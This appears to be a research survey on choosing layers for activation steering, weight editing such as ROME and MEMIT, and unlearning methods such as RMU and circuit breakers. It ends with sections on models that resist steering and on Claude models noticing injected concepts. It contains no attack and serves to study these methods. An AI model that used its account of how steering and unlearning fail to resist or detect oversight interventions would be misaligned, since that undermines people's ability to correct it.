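Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, asked how much steering would improve if each prompt had its own layer. They tested 13 behaviours, such as narcissism and willingness to accept a new goal, in two older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. At seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, they computed

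log p(target answer) − log p(other answer)

and fitted a straight line. The slope of this line is the question's *steerability*. A slope of 1 means that raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 2.7, and a negative slope means that steering backfires.

Gadgil and colleagues first found the oracle layer for each question, the one with the steepest slope. Steering there raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen over the best fixed layer for each behaviour. The oracle layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

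These figures are upper limits, since finding the oracle layer requires knowing the target answer and trying every layer. They could also be large even if nothing about a question predicted its best layer. Suppose all 32 layers of Llama had the same average steerability of 1.26, and each question's slope varied independently from layer to layer with a standard deviation of 0.3. The steepest of the 32 slopes would then average 1.26 + 2.07 × 0.3 ≈ 1.88, a 49% gain.

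Gadgil and colleagues also prove that the best layer can depend on the input, by constructing a tiny model with four possible inputs. Steering at layer 1 helps two of the inputs and hurts the other two, while steering at layer 2 does the reverse. The proof doesn't establish how common this is in real models. In practice, the benefit of choosing a layer for each input depends on how much of the oracle's gain a predictor can recover from the prompt alone.

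Their predictor, W2S, works as follows:

1. Steer each training question at every layer and record its best layer.
2. Drop the layers that are not best for any training question. This leaves about 24 of 32 layers in Llama and 35 of 40 in Qwen.
3. Convert each question into a vector of 3,072 numbers with a text-embedding model from OpenAI.
4. Train a small neural network to predict the best layer from that vector.
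5. For a new prompt, compute the embedding, predict a layer, and add that layer's ordinary difference-of-means vector at the last token.

The table compares average steerability at the best fixed layer and at the predicted layer. The predictor was trained only on ordinary prompts. The other four settings add a sentence saying that the model does or does not have the trait, either in the system message or before the question.

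| Prompt | Llama 2, fixed | Llama 2, predicted | Qwen1.5, fixed | Qwen1.5, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1.259 | 1.502 | 1.493 | 1.675 |
| System message affirms trait | 1.422 | 1.821 | 1.427 | 1.685 |
| System message denies trait | 1.503 | 1.902 | 1.143 | 1.472 |
| User message affirms trait | 1.140 | 1.674 | 1.295 | 1.454 |
| User message denies trait | 1.028 | 1.172 | 0.939 | 1.154 |

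On ordinary prompts, the predictor gained 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, roughly a third and a seventh of the oracle's gain. On altered prompts it gained between 12% and 47%, so it did not depend on the exact training format. The alteration was mild, though, adding only one sentence to questions from the same 13 datasets. The predictor also gained 13% and 10% when a network computed a new steering vector for each prompt.

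The predictor often misses the best layer, but it can still help because each question's second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average. Gadgil and colleagues used this to make training easier. They labeled each question with whichever of its top two or three layers was most often best across the dataset, and steerability improved further.

Other tests of W2S, on truthfulness and safety, measured how far steering shifts the log-probability of a good response relative to a bad one. Predicted layers did better in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-5.5's ratings showed no loss of fluency or coherence in the generated text, but they did not cover whether the text had become more truthful or safer.

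Steering the top two predicted layers instead of one raised multiple-choice steerability from 1.50 to 1.75 in Llama and from 1.68 to 2.09 in Qwen, but adding a third layer lowered it slightly in both. Gadgil and colleagues call this sequential steering because the later layer receives the already steered state, while the TopoSteer study calls the same method simultaneous steering. With vectors computed separately for each prompt, adding a second layer roughly halved steerability in both models. The second layer might have pushed the models too far, since a vector fitted to one prompt could already produce most of the needed change. But extra layers increased steerability with these vectors on the truthfulness and safety data, so overshoot can't be the whole explanation.

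### Predicting the layer or predicting the answer

The result for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, suggests another way a layer predictor could succeed. At the fixed layer, average steerability was 0.229, and steering moved only 52% of the questions in the intended direction. Using predicted layers raised these figures to 0.985 and 78%. A vector that pushes about half the questions the wrong way may be promoting one answer label regardless of the question. If vectors at other layers promote the other label, a predictor could improve steering a lot by identifying the right label and picking a layer whose vector promotes it.

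*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* compared two ways of choosing three layers to steer, using yes-or-no questions about six traits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. An exhaustive search tried all 4,960 sets of three layers for each question and kept the set that most increased the probability of the answer matching the trait. A greedy method tested each layer alone and took the top three. It came within 2.6 points of the exhaustive search in every case, which makes sense if neighbouring layers have similar vectors and can replace each other.

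Both searches can be run only when the right answer is known, so the study trained a small network to rank the layers from an embedding of the prompt, using the greedy method's single-layer effects as training targets. On questions where the model did not already give the matching answer a probability of at least 99%, the network's top three layers recovered 93% of the exhaustive search's gain in Llama and 66% in Aya.

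The control used a simple classifier to predict whether Yes or No matched the trait, then steered one of two fixed sets of three layers, one set for each answer. It did not rank layers for individual prompts. The table gives the average gain in percentage points on the same questions, with a coefficient of 1 at each of the three layers.

| How the three layers were chosen | Llama-3-8B | Aya-8B |
|---|---|---|
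| Same layers for all prompts, LayerNavigator | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Same layers for all prompts, best set on training data | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, chosen by predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Predicted layers for each prompt | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Exhaustive search, using the right answer | 32.5 | 21.7 |

In Llama, using the known answer to choose between two fixed sets of layers worked as well as ranking the layers separately for every prompt. In Aya, the two fixed sets did much better than the separate rankings, which did no better than one well-chosen set. The study concludes that much of the usable benefit comes from predicting the answer. This weakens the case that a model represents a trait at different layers for different prompts.

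Finding the control's two fixed sets took 992,000 steered runs for each trait and steering schedule, compared with 6,400 for the ranker's training data. With a budget of 6,400 runs, the two sets still won all 12 comparisons in Aya but lost 8 of 12 in Llama. Layer prediction may therefore be an efficient way to get the benefit, even if it adds no benefit of its own.

The study also reports that layers found by exhaustive search for a given prompt worked better on that prompt than layers found for another prompt with the same answer. I put little weight on this, because the search selected the layers with the largest effect on that prompt, so no other layers could have beaten them.

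W2S had no such control, and most of its evidence comes from similar two-answer questions. Its gains on longer responses are harder to explain by a preference for one label, but it would be useful to test the two explanations separately there.

### The cost of the extra choices

A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers. With five possible coefficients at each layer, that makes 620,000 settings, so a full search is impractical for most uses. The greedy method is a reasonable shortcut, provided the researcher also tests the layers together and at lower coefficients.

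Choosing a layer for each prompt also needs more data. W2S used 400 training questions per behaviour, which meant about 77,000 steered runs in Llama 2. Gadgil and colleagues point out that their fixed-layer baseline used the same sweep, but choosing a fixed layer needs less data. The two-stage search in *How Far Can You Steer?* needs at most about 9,200 runs with its smallest validation set. Once trained, W2S adds less than a second per prompt.

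*SYNC* (2026) describes earlier findings that, when several behaviours are steered at once, their vectors interfere less if each has its own layer. It also notes that fixed layer assignments require a lot of computation in advance for every combination of behaviours.

Training steering vectors jointly across layers also makes results from different studies harder to compare. Heyman and Vandeputte found that vectors trained jointly for all layers were nearly at right angles to vectors trained for one layer at a time, even when they compared vectors for the same layer. In joint training, the later layers shape each vector, so it may not work alone, and researchers can infer little from its direction about what that layer contributes by itself.

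*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) compared methods at one common layer because standard methods damage the output when applied at too many layers. The layer chosen was the one where the two classes were best separated relative to their spread. Using the same layer for every method removes the advantage of steering more layers, but it can still penalise a method that works best at a different layer. A fairer comparison would tune the layers and coefficients for each method, using the same number of steered runs. It would also include a single layer at a higher coefficient, to check whether steering extra layers adds anything that stronger steering at one layer doesn't.

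## Choosing which layers' weights to change

A weight edit stays in the model, so editing a badly chosen layer may spoil answers that nobody tested. Many methods for editing facts first find the layers that recall the fact, then change the weights there. Researchers disagree about whether finding those layers helps with the edit.

### Causal tracing on one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find those layers. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the procedure runs as follows, with invented probabilities:

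1. **Clean run.** Run the prompt normally and store the activation at every token and layer. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90.
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", three times as large as the usual spread of embeddings. Little information about the subject survives, and "Paris" falls to 0.05.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but put back the stored activation at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation follow from it. "Paris" rises to 0.45.

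The *indirect effect* of that activation is

P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40

which is 47% of the 0.85 that the noise removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the information passes through.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a state had a large effect in two places on the map. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. The other was the last token of the subject ("Tower") in the middle layers, where restoring a single state at layer 15 brought back 8.7 of the lost 18.6 percentage points.

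Meng and colleagues then restored only the outputs of MLPs or of attention blocks. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Restoring ten layers locates the effect less precisely, since an effect plotted at layer 17 comes from layers 13 to 22 together. When they restored an early state but held the later MLPs at their corrupted values, most of the effect disappeared. The early state seems to matter because the middle MLPs take it as input.

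These are averages, and some facts don't fit them. The decisive token for the location of Mitsubishi Electric was "Mitsubishi", not the last token of the name.

### ROME: one edit at one layer

Meng and colleagues turned this result into an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the MLP's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value Wk for each key k. (Vectors are columns here, so the matrix stands on the left.) To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME needs a key and a value:

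- The key k* is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several random opening texts.
- The value v* is a vector that makes "Rome" the likely answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. Gradient descent finds it. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.

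The edit is then

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C is computed from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia articles and records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k* cancels the fraction and gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which should be small when k has little in common with k*.

For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, the centre of the MLP effect. When they tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token, edits at layer 18 and the last subject token carried over best to rephrased prompts, which agrees with the map. Across 7,500 false facts, the new answer became more probable than the true one on 100% of direct prompts, after rounding, and on 96.4% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects, whose facts should not change, the true answer was more probable than the new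 one in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before.

The ROME paper compared its edit with fine-tuning attention weights at layer 33, where attention had its largest effect. Both edited models completed the direct prompt with "Rome". But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the attention-edited model described a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited one called it the symbol of Rome and placed it opposite St. Peter's Basilica. The late edit seems to have made the model produce "Rome" only for one phrasing, much as late steering can promote a single word. The two edits differ in layer, component and method, so the layer may not fully explain the results.

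The same paper has evidence that the best layer depends on the editing method. As a baseline, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the MLP weights of one layer at a time on 50 facts. Plain fine-tuning worked best at layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and layer 21 of GPT-J, a 28-layer model. When they capped how far any weight could move, they chose layer 0 in both models. None of these layers is near the one ROME uses. Causal tracing gives the same map whichever editing method is used, so it can't explain these differences.

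### MEMIT: spreading the edit

ROME breaks down after a few dozen edits. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once by dividing each change among several layers. To pick the layers, they ran causal tracing on GPT-J with and without working MLPs at the last subject token, and chose the range where the two results differed most, layers 3 to 8. For GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers, they used layers 6 to 10.

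MEMIT first finds, for each fact, a state z at the last edited layer m that would produce the new answer. It then works upwards, and asks each layer l to supply

r_l = (z − h_m) / (m − l + 1)

In GPT-J, layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap. MEMIT runs the partly edited model again, and layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, which is another sixth of the original. Layer 8 closes whatever is left. Running the model again after each step serves the same purpose as recomputing steering vectors. The weight change at each layer is

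Δ = R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where K holds the keys of all the new facts, R holds their r_l vectors, and C₀ is a weighted version of ROME's C that protects existing memories.

The table shows results for GPT-J after 10,000 edits. The first two columns give the percentage of prompts on which the new answer is more probable than the true one. The last column gives the percentage of prompts about similar, unedited subjects on which the true answer is still more probable.

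| | Direct prompts | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, one layer | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, six layers | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's scores are about what choosing between the two answers at random would give, so the model has probably lost the facts altogether. With only a few edits, ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts better than MEMIT's, but they also affected answers about similar subjects slightly more.

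ROME and MEMIT differ in more than the number of layers they edit. MEMIT solves for all the facts jointly, while ROME adds them one by one. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that both pursue the same objective, but ROME forces the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT allows some error. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) removed one of these differences by giving MEMIT one fact at a time. The model still forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT, though both methods increasingly damaged its facts about similar subjects.

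An ablation in the MEMIT paper, which compares five sets of MLP layers, isolates the effect of layer choice better. Using more layers improved all three measures, and a set of late layers with little causal effect did considerably worse. This is good evidence against editing late layers, but weaker evidence for choosing layers by causal tracing, because the other four sets were all inside the traced region and none tested the early or middle layers just outside it.

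Later studies often reuse these settings. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) ran MEMIT at layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and 5 to 10 of a LLaMA model. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to change moral judgements in GPT-2 XL. It did no tracing of its own and used the default layer from EasyEdit, a software library of editing methods. But tracing experiments on facts about places and people give little reason to expect the same layer to suit moral judgements.

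### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

When Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts for ROME, tracing effects and editing success both peaked in the middle layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the two also agree for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, then a fact that traces to layer 17 should be easier to change at layer 17 than a fact that traces to layer 5.

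They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of these traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example to layers 1–3 or 16–20. They edited every fact at nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. (They count layers from 1, so their layer 6 is almost certainly the one that the MEMIT paper calls layer 5.) They measured success mainly by the *rewrite score*, the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

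(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

They measured the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers, using the token with the largest effect. They then fitted linear regressions to the rewrite scores and compared R², the fraction of the variation in those scores that each regression explains.

For ROME, the choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6.

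The 94.7% is less informative than it sounds because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation is probably the difference between layer 28 and the rest, which left very little for tracing to explain. Results on the harder measures are more convincing because the layer alone left most of the variation unexplained, and tracing still accounted for hardly any of it. For rephrased prompts, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. For similar subjects, the figures were 1.1% and 1.5%.

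Hase and colleagues also checked whether most facts are too spread out across layers for the test to work. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

Tracing might predict the success of edits other than inserting a false fact, so Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis for four more editing problems. The table gives R² for the edit layer alone and how much tracing adds to it.

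| Goal of the edit | ROME: layer alone | ROME: added by tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer alone | Fine-tuning five layers: added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a false answer likely | 0.947 | 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.002 |
| Make the corrupted run's answer likely | 0.294 | 0.015 | 0.751 | 0.001 |
| Make the true answer unlikely | 0.857 | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.002 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 0.880 | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.011 |
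| Make the true answer likely despite a noisy subject | 0.422 | 0.003 | 0.634 | 0.032 |

The last problem is the most similar to causal tracing because it uses the same noisy input and target. Even on this problem, tracing added only three percentage points, and the problem has little practical use. Hase and colleagues conclude that people editing a fact should ignore its trace and always choose an early-to-middle layer. They tested only simple facts in models of at most 6 billion parameters, and they warn that larger models may behave differently.

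### One fact, several traced layers

A fact's trace can also change with the wording of the prompt. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

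Two of these prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL's computation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so everything it computes at the subject is identical in both prompts. Yet the trace peaks at layer 16 for one and layer 20 for the other. The difference must come from how the rest of the prompt uses what the model looked up about the Eiffel Tower, or from random noise in the method, rather than from the lookup itself. The peak of a single trace is therefore a poor estimate of where the model stores a fact.

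Benz and colleagues picked these examples by hand to demonstrate a software tool, and they say the variability needs proper study. They note that the traces tended to fall in a similar region of the model. This fits the view that tracing can suggest a broad range of layers for a given model, but not the specific layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Can an edit override a fact stored elsewhere?

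Editing layer 6 can change a fact that traces to layers 16–20. Hase and colleagues suggest that this happens because the edit overrides what other layers contribute. Suppose six layers each add one unit in favour of "Paris", and the model gives whichever answer has the larger total. An edit that adds seven units for "Rome" will change the answer, whether it comes before, between or after those six layers. ROME's search for v* encourages this kind of override, because it runs the rest of the model and adjusts the vector until the model answers "Rome".

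Hase and colleagues find their own explanation surprising because, citing an earlier study of BERT, they say that a transformer's layers can't be rearranged freely without great damage. The ROME paper cites the same study as evidence that reordering layers does little harm. They could both be partly right, since Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring layers did little damage in most of the network but a lot at the ends. An override should then work from many middle layers and fail close to the output, which is roughly what happens with ROME.

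The override explanation also predicts that the model will process an inserted answer differently from the original one. Benz and colleagues tested this with the logit lens. In the unedited GPT-2 XL, "South" (for South Africa) became the top prediction after "Elon Musk was born in" around layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. Tracing pointed to layer 7 for this fact, and editing there gave similar results. These results are consistent with the override explanation, but they cover only one fact.

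A further prediction is that a strong enough edit should work in places with no special connection to the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on truthfulness, using the 16 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that inference-time intervention would select by probe accuracy. With ordinary difference-of-means vectors, these heads clearly beat 16 random ones. Wang and Veitch then replaced the vectors with small weight changes, restricted to the chosen heads and trained on pairs of truthful and false answers to make the truthful answer relatively more likely.

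The trained edits at the probe-selected heads worked about as well as training all 1,024 heads. Trained edits at random heads often did just as well, so this result is not strong evidence that the probe-selected heads control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched training all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

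They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour. I think they are right about the kind of claim they tested, though the other 19 heads didn't match the full training, so location still mattered somewhat when the edit was very small. The experiment also covered only attention heads and one behaviour, not which MLP layer to edit for a fact. Its result agrees with those for trained steering vectors, which worked at many more layers than difference-of-means vectors usually do. The better the researcher can optimise the change, the less its location seems to matter for the behaviour it was optimised for.

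### When the location does matter

If an edit only overrides a fact, the old answer should survive somewhere in the model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing which sport Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B associate with various athletes. They compared choosing components by causal tracing with choosing the layers that first add the fact to the athlete's representation. To find those layers, they trained a probe at each layer to read the athlete's sport. They then edited the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, and left alone the later components that turn that information into an answer.

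A probe like this isn't possible for general facts, because their answers don't fall into a few categories. The researchers instead identified the components that write the answer directly into the output, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

They fine-tuned only the selected components, with a loss that rewards the new answer and penalises changes to other facts and to ordinary text. The number of trainable parameters was the same for causal tracing, for the lookup layers and for a random selection. The lookup layers did better in several tests:

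- **Multiple choice.** The edits used sentences to complete, and the test asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice questions. Only edits at the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful extent. They produced the new answer over 40% more often than the other selections did.
- **Relearning.** The researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested the other half. Up to 63% of the removed information came back after edits at causally traced components, and about 20% after edits at the lookup layers.
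- **Probing.** After edits chosen by causal tracing, probes in the early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly. After edits at the lookup layers, they mostly could not.

The probing result is the best evidence for the override explanation, because it shows the old fact still present in a model that gives the new answer. Using probes to compare the methods is slightly circular, since probes also helped choose the lookup layers, but the other two tests don't have this problem. Editing random MLPs did not give the same benefit, so the gain doesn't come only from avoiding attention.

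The advantage varied by task, and most selections performed about the same when the edit reassigned every player of one sport to golf. Relearning was informative only for the athlete edits, because on general facts it did not restore the old answers, whichever components had been edited.

Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, although they present them as a reply. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't predict where an edit will produce a new answer. Guo and colleagues also found that causal tracing was no better than updating the whole model, and often worse. They got better results with a different method, judged by stricter tests. An override may be enough to correct an outdated answer, but it isn't enough to remove dangerous knowledge. For that, the layers that supply the knowledge are the better target.

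### Each measure can favour a different layer

The usual tests of an edit ask different questions, and the evidence on layers differs between them.

| Question after moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome | Evidence on the layer |
|---|---|
| Does the original prompt give "Rome"? | ROME in GPT-J: nearly any layer but the last |
| Do rephrased prompts give "Rome"? | ROME in GPT-2 XL: middle layers, with a peak at 18 of 48 |
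| Is the Louvre still in Paris? | ROME: middle layers in GPT-2 XL, hardly any difference between layers in GPT-J |
| Is the Eiffel Tower still a tower? | Four methods in GPT-J: later layers |
| Does the model survive thousands of edits? | MEMIT in GPT-J: several early-to-middle layers, not late ones |

The fourth question is about what Meng and colleagues call essence drift. In one of their examples, a model fine-tuned to say that Liberty Island is in Scotland also began describing it as a university campus. Hase and colleagues estimated this drift by having the unedited model describe each subject, then measuring how much less probability the edited model assigned to those descriptions. Editing later layers generally gave better results on this measure, contrary to the trend on the other measures. When they averaged all the scores, the differences between layers shrank and the best layers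 were slightly closer to the middle of the model.

An edit at almost any layer could therefore pass a test that uses only the original prompt. Rephrased prompts show clearer differences between layers and are easy to add. It is also worth checking the subject's other properties, because choosing by rephrased prompts alone could favour a layer where the edit changes too much.

There is little evidence on which layer best withstands many edits. *Model Editing at Scale* compares methods rather than layers, and MEMIT's ablation covers five sets of layers in one model. A layer that works well for one edit may work badly for a thousand, so anyone planning many edits should compare layers using about as many edits as they plan to make.

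An edit can damage a model for reasons unrelated to the layer. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica", and this one edit raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text about 50-fold. This happened because ROME's formula divides by a number that can become tiny when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. If layers are compared using the original ROME, a few such collapses could determine which layer scores best. A corrected version, R-ROME, avoids the problem.

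### Choosing the edit layer automatically

Tracing every fact takes a lot of computation and, on Hase and colleagues' evidence, doesn't help. Two methods from 2026 use quantities that are easier to compute. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) picks the layer whose MLP responds most strongly to the fact:

l* = the layer l with the largest ‖g(x W_in)‖

It then edits that layer and its two neighbours, because editing several layers worked better. The score depends only on the input, not on the new answer or how the change will affect the rest of the model. Some layers may also have larger MLP activations than others on every text, in which case the rule would choose the same layer for almost every fact. Comparing the rule with always choosing that layer would show whether choosing a layer for each fact helps.

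*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers using gradients, which indicate how sensitive the desired answer is to small changes at each layer. Gradients reflect what an edit does more closely than tracing effects do. With R-ROME on a question-answering dataset, the selected layers improved the overall score by an average of 8.69% over random layers in three models.

Random layers are an easy baseline to beat in editing, because they will sometimes be near the output, where edits work badly. A fixed early-to-middle layer, which Hase and colleagues recommend, would be harder to beat. The gain over random layers shows that the gradients carry some information about where to edit, but not how much of the gain could come from just avoiding the late layers.

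Newer models may have no established default layer. Benz and colleagues used ROME to edit layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it gave Berlin as the capital of Madagascar, and "Berlin" was the top prediction from layer 23 onwards. This shows that layer 5, at a normalised depth of about 0.16, can work, but not that it works best. Testing five or six layers in the first half of the model, and scoring the edits on rephrased prompts and similar subjects, seems a better use of computation than tracing.

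### Training on a chosen layer's activations

Some safety methods train weights with a loss on the activations of chosen layers, so the researcher has to choose both where to measure the loss and which weights to train. Only weights at or before the measured layer can affect the loss, so the first choice limits the second.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), and aims to remove hazardous knowledge about subjects such as biological weapons. It pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps those on harmless text where they were:

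loss = ‖h_l(hazardous) − c u‖² + λ ‖h_l(harmless) − h_l,original(harmless)‖²

Here u is a fixed random vector of length 1, c sets the strength of the push, and λ sets the weight on preserving harmless text. The researchers searched for the best layer. In Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer model, they measured the loss at layer 7 and trained weights only in layers 5 to 7. They found this was enough, and training fewer layers also saves memory.

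*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) tested RMU at other depths and found it less effective in middle and later layers. Part of the reason appears to be the fixed c, which is small relative to the activations at a late layer. Setting c in proportion to the activation's original length made unlearning effective at most layers. RMU's better results at early layers therefore depend partly on the choice of c, a calibration problem that also distorts steering sweeps.

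*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) uses a similar idea to stop a model from completing harmful answers. One loss term penalises any remaining similarity in direction between the new and original activations on harmful text, and a second preserves the original activations on harmless text. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small additions to the weights of all layers up to 20. Their ablations, which varied the training data and the form of the loss, support the method but don't show what layers 10 and 20 contribute. Testing that would require applying the loss at other layers, scaling it to each layer's activations, and repeating the attacks and relearning tests at every setting.

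## How far safety findings depend on the layer chosen

Researchers also use probing and steering to learn what a model can do or what it represents about its situation. They may add a vector to see whether the model notices the interference, or fit a probe to see whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use. Others then repeat the result as a fact about the model, often without mentioning the layer. Readers can better judge such a finding if they know which layer the researchers used, how they chose it, whether they reported results from other layers, and whether the conclusion would hold at a different one.

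How much the choice of layer matters depends on the claim. One good layer is enough to show that a model can do something. The measured rate at which it does so depends on the layer and the steering strength as much as on the model. Comparing how often two models do it also requires comparable layers in both.

The choice of layer can lead to three errors. Testing a poor layer can produce a false negative when the effect exists at another layer. Reporting only the best layer can inflate an effect. Testing models at layers that aren't comparable can create a difference between them or hide one.

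Reporting the result from the highest-scoring layer can inflate a finding in two ways. Part of the score may be luck, which retesting that layer on a fresh test set removes. The layers may also really differ, and a fresh test set won't change that. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 4% of responses when researchers steer at layer 33, and in 1% at most other layers. A fresh test at layer 33 will give about 4% again, because the measurement was accurate. The figure is misleading only if someone takes it as a rate for the model as a whole.

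### Models that resist steering

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* is a well-documented example because it reports how the researchers chose their layers. They asked models to explain, for example, how to calculate a probability, while steering them with an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature, such as one for human body positions. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with a phrase like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question, even though the steering continued. The researchers counted a response as resistant if the model explicitly started again and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

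| Model | Steering layer | Depth | Resistant responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 0.41 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 0.59 | below 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22 | 0.48 | below 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 0.62 | below 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.62 | below 1% |

The researchers aimed for a layer about 0.6 of the way through every model. For Gemma-2-27B, autoencoders existed only for layers 10, 22 and 34, so they ran all experiments at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it showed more resistance. For Llama-3.3-70B, the features came from an autoencoder trained on layer 50, but they added them at layer 33 because the results there were better and easier to interpret. They made this choice before the main experiments on which features cause the resistance, and they acknowledge that choosing layers by their results could introduce bias.

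The choice of layer does not undermine the claim that resistance exists. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart, so picking a favourable layer can't have created the effect. A more serious worry is that a direction from layer 50 may mean something else at layer 33, so the model might be reacting to a mismatched vector. Another of the paper's experiments avoided this problem by using 62 vectors built from Wikipedia article titles, with activations taken from the steering layer itself. It still found resistance in 3.6% of responses (95% interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

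The 3.8% rate is harder to interpret. Its standard error, based on 4,877 responses, is about 0.3 percentage points, so picking the better of two equally good layers would add less than 0.2 points by luck. The rate on 20 new prompts was 5.0%, which also suggests that luck played little part. But both rates come from layer 33 and don't show what happens at other layers. The rate also depends on steering strength. The researchers calibrated the strength separately for each feature, and when they used one strength for all features, the rate never rose above about 1.0%.

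The comparison between models is the weakest of the three claims. The researchers steered the 70B model at a depth of 0.41 and three of the four smaller models at about 0.6. If earlier steering is easier to correct, as they suggest, some of the gap between 3.8% and less than 1% could come from depth. Gemma-2-27B is some evidence against this, since it rarely resisted even at a depth of 0.48 and at the better of two layers, but it belongs to a different model family. A cleaner test would steer Llama-3.1-8B at layer 13 and Llama-3.3-70B at layer 48, so that each model is also tested at the other's depth. The researchers already decline to attribute the gap to size because the models also differ in architecture and training, and the difference in steering depth is a further reason not to.

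### Noticing an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice a steering vector added to their activations. Lindsey told a model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector for a word such as "dust", and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, said it noticed something before naming the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The success rate peaked sharply at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

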